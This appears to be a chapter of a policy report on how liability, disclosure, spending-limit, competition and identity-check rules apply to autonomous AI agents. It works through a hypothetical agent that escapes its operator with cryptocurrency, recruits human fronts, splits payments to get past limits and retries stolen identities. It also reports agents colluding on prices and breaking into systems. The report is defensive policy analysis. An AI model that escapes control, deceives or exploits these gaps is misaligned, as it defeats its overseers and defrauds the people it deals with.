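Courts can already hold an agent's owner responsible in many cases. Nearly every US state has adopted a law under which software can form a contract on someone's behalf even if no person reviewed the contract. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system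 from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a contractor's unpaid bill. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

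Criminal law is harder to apply to agents because fraud usually requires intent. Qwen's operators had told it only to make money, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that any person meant to cheat the strangers it invoiced. Consumer protection law is easier to apply, since America's Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive practice without proving intent. Neither helps much if the agent has no owner, or if the owner is a front with almost no money. Lawmakers could require a deposit or insurance before an agent may trade, as many American states do for building contractors.

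### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since August 2026, the EU has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The US has no general federal rule, but several states have narrower ones. Illinois, for example, requires employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring to tell workers and applicants about it.

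California's 2019 law on bots shows how wording written for people can leave gaps. It prohibits intentionally misleading someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An owner who never considered whether the bot would mislead anyone may not have had that intent. The law also wouldn't obviously cover Luna's job interviews, where the AI was buying labour, not selling anything.

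Disclosure gives people the chance to refuse, but many won't refuse. Luna's mural painter still finished the job, and voters in the election experiments still changed their minds. Disclosure probably helps more with decisions people can make slowly, such as whether to become a company's director, because they have time to ask who else is involved.

### Limits on signing and spending

Companies can restrict what AI agents may sign, as they have long done with junior staff. Andon Labs, for example, approved Luna's large purchases. Visa and Mastercard have introduced payment systems for AI agents that let customers set conditions on what the agents buy.

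A badly written spending limit is easy to get around. If an agent may spend up to $500 at a time, it can make ten payments of $499 and spend $4,990 without approval. A cap on its daily total would prevent this, but the agent could still pay one dollar to sign a contract that obliges its employer to buy a warehouse later. Employers should therefore limit the kinds of commitment an agent can make as well as the amounts.

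If an agent orders 1,000 chairs when the company's internal limit is 100, a court may still hold the company to the order because the supplier reasonably believed the agent had authority to place it. A credential showing the limit would let the supplier check. Neither the internal limit nor the credential constrains an agent that uses a front's bank card, because that agent faces only the limits the bank sets for the front.

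### Competition law

Competition authorities can act when AI systems divide a market or fix prices, but a price-fixing case in the US or the EU requires some form of agreement or coordination between companies. If real companies had run the vending machines whose agents emailed one another about minimum prices, a regulator could have used the emails as evidence. It would be much harder to prosecute companies whose pricing programs learned to punish price cuts without exchanging messages, because companies may lawfully watch their rivals' prices and respond.

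Some lawmakers have begun to adapt competition law to algorithms. Since 2022, China's antimonopoly law has specifically prohibited companies from using algorithms to engage in monopolistic conduct. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts pricing software shared by competitors, but a violation still requires an agreement or coercion, so the law would probably not cover two shops that independently choose the same model.

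Regulators could ask companies to show how their pricing software responds when a rival cuts its price. This might be a better test than banning every parallel price rise, since competing shops also raise prices together when their costs go up. Regulators could also require companies to report confidential deals that give an AI system computing power. Somebody could then see how many companies had accepted before choosing a penalty, as in the ten-firm game.

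### Workers who report

A worker may be the only person who sees that something is wrong. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they extend to contractors and suppliers as well as employees. California's SB 53 protects staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It would not protect the electrician in the server-room example, who is self-employed and has never met anyone from an AI company.

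The worker needs a place to report his suspicion more than he needs protection from dismissal. Police at most stations wouldn't know how to handle a complaint that a client might be software. In the earlier example with five workers, a well-known hotline that doubled each worker's chance of reporting would cut the agent's chance of going unreported from 59 to 33 percent.

Rewarding people who report hidden AI agents could also help. The US Treasury can pay 10 to 30 percent of a money laundering penalty to the people whose reports led to it. But a hidden agent may have no money left to pay a penalty, so a government might have to fund the rewards itself.

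### One agent, three requests

Suppose an AI agent has escaped its operator with $5,000 in cryptocurrency and is trying to open a bank account, rent computing power, and hire a contractor to install a server.

| Request | Agent alone | With a stolen identity | With a willing front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Fails, because it has no identity documents | Fails if the bank compares the document with a live face | Succeeds, but the bank may later question payments that don't fit the front's income |
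| Rented computing | Succeeds only with a host that takes cryptocurrency and asks few questions | May succeed until the real person sees the bill | Succeeds, unless a large order prompts the host to ask what it is for |
| Contractor | May succeed if the contractor accepts cryptocurrency | Usually succeeds, since contractors seldom check documents | Succeeds, unless the contractor insists on meeting whoever makes the decisions |

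Disclosure rules would require the agent to tell the contractor that it was an AI, but a misaligned agent could ignore them. The agent's spending limits stopped applying when it left its operator. Competition law does not cover a single small customer. The bank's identity check is by far the strongest obstacle, but the agent can get past it if a person agrees to act as its front.

Computing companies are an obvious place to add another check. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers, but it hadn't finalised the rule two years later. Any such rule would still not cover providers in other countries or people who rent out their own machines.

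In an invented example, the bank stops 80 percent of stolen identities, the computing company 50 percent and the contractor 20 percent. An agent using a stolen identity then gets through all three checks with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8 percent. If the computing company trusts any customer with a working bank card, its check adds nothing and the probability rises to 16 percent.

An agent can also keep trying. With an 8 percent chance of success per attempt, it has a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts with different identities. People who commit fraud also try repeatedly, but software can submit applications day and night. Banks and computing companies would do better if they shared information about failed attempts, so that repeated applications looked more suspicious.

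A rule that named a responsible person for each agent would mainly affect the willing front. Suppose the agent offers him $500, and he thinks he has a 5 percent chance of a $20,000 fine. His expected fine is $1,000, so he should refuse. The agent could offer $1,500 instead, but that would use nearly a third of its money before it had rented any computers. The front might also take the payment, keep the bank card and disappear.

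### How official bodies and developers judge the danger

Banks and contractors meet an agent only when it asks them for something. Developers and official bodies try to find out earlier what a model could do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list seven abilities that could help an AI system escape human control:

- acting independently on long plans
- deceiving people
- working out what people believe and want
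- understanding its own situation, such as whether it is in a test
- evading oversight
- persuading people
- copying itself and keeping the copies running

Experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough. The danger also depends on whether a system tends to use these abilities against people's wishes, and on what people allow it to do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues give making payments and opening accounts as examples of permissions that matter, so the risk depends on what a bank allows an agent to do as well as on the agent's skill.

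A February 2026 assessment concluded that AI systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. Later that year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and agents in AISI's hacking exercise targeted real people. Neither incident came close to a lasting loss of control, but both suggest that the assessment underestimated what agents will do without being asked.

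Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. The current wording is in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the latest version the company listed as of July. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. The company would then have to make a documented case that the risk was acceptable before releasing the model to outsiders.

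Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. It recommends lighter security than for its most serious research thresholds, because manipulation would cause harm more slowly and society could defend itself. Google DeepMind (2026) tests models by measuring how well they change people's minds and how often they try manipulative tactics, as it did in its trial of Gemini 3 Pro.

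The company includes the threshold in its rules on misuse, which cover people using a model to cause harm. Under its separate rules on misalignment, it looks for stealth, awareness of the model's situation, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model would need the same skill to manipulate people for its own ends as for a user's, so the tests for this threshold would still be informative. But the safeguards against misuse apply only to release outside the company, and a misaligned model might start by manipulating the company's own staff.

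OpenAI, by contrast, used to track persuasion as one of its main categories of risk but removed it in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

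OpenAI's stated reasons were that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The company still deals with persuasion outside the framework, by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse such as influence operations.

Fortune (2025) reported that the change divided safety experts. Some welcomed the framework's clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Others, including former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, were concerned.

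OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for mass persuasion than for the routes to power described here. Experiments so far suggest that persuasion has modest effects that fade, far short of thousands of deaths. But a test for immediate or irreversible harm works better for weapons than for influence that builds up over years, because the result might be irreversible even if people could have reversed each step. Bollinger and colleagues similarly criticize risk-based regulation for assuming that people can foresee the harms.

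OpenAI also studies whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources, but treats this as a research area, without the fixed thresholds of a tracked category. Its definition of this ability includes committing illegal acts that add up to severe harm, so an agent that built up money and influence lawfully, as in Carlsmith's peaceful route, would fall outside it.

The framework is likely to change again. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face attack. The changes it described concerned monitoring, alignment and computer security, not persuasion. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach its highest cybersecurity threshold.

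The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills the gap. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google and OpenAI both signed the code, so OpenAI has to assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework doesn't track it.

### What nobody tests much

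| Ability | Public evidence | Threshold at Google DeepMind or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading and manipulating | Trials with more than 100,000 people | Exploratory at Google DeepMind; none at OpenAI |
| Copying itself and getting computing power | Repeated tests by AISI and METR | Research area at OpenAI |
| Earning money | Simulations and a few dozen small businesses | None of its own |
| Recruiting and directing people | A few cases, such as Luna and the 2023 CAPTCHA test | None |
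| Becoming hard for an institution to replace | Case studies and invented scenarios | None |

The table reflects what is easy to measure. A tester can run a persuasion trial in an afternoon, but a realistic recruitment test would need real people, who may be upset to learn that the job they took was part of an experiment. Testing dependence would take years. Developers could still do more than they do now. They could give an agent a budget and a harmless project, such as organising a street fair, and record how many people it recruited, what it told them, and whether it asked for more authority than it needed. Developers could tell participants that some of the organisers were AI systems without saying which.

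Google DeepMind and OpenAI both rely on society to handle some of the danger from persuasion. That is reasonable only if banks, courts and employers have checks that work against AI systems, and most of them haven't tested theirs.

### What strict checks cost

Suppose one in 100,000 applicants for a bank account is a misaligned agent, and a strict check catches 90 percent of these agents but wrongly turns away 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million applicants, the check would stop nine of the ten agents and about 10,000 lawful applicants. Many of those lawful applicants would be people who already struggle with identity checks, such as refugees and people without a permanent address.

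Account forms that require a birth date would put lawful AI agents at a disadvantage to agents willing to invent one. Banks could instead offer limited accounts to agents that are declared as AI and have a named owner, which would give honest developers a reason to identify their systems.

Requiring proof of identity for everything people do online would threaten anonymous speech. South Korea made large websites verify their commenters' identities from 2007. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one internet company, and the country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down the following year. Public access to ownership registers can also intrude on owners' privacy, and the EU's highest court ended general access for that reason in 2022.

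Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. If registering and insuring an agent cost $5,000 a year, a business with $100,000 in revenue would spend 5 percent of it, while one with $1 billion would spend 0.0005 percent. Large cloud companies such as Google and Alibaba already sell identity services for agents. If websites accepted only agents with credentials from a few such companies, those companies could decide who was allowed to run an agent. More institutions might then rely on the same few models and risk failing together.

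Governments could reduce these burdens by setting stricter requirements for higher-stakes activities. An agent might be allowed to post comments or spend $100 a month anonymously, but need a named person and a deposit to employ people or rent a thousand servers. An agent could try to stay below the limit by splitting its activity among 50 small accounts, so banks would have to look for accounts acting together. This would require collecting more information about everyone's payments, including those of people who have never used an AI agent.
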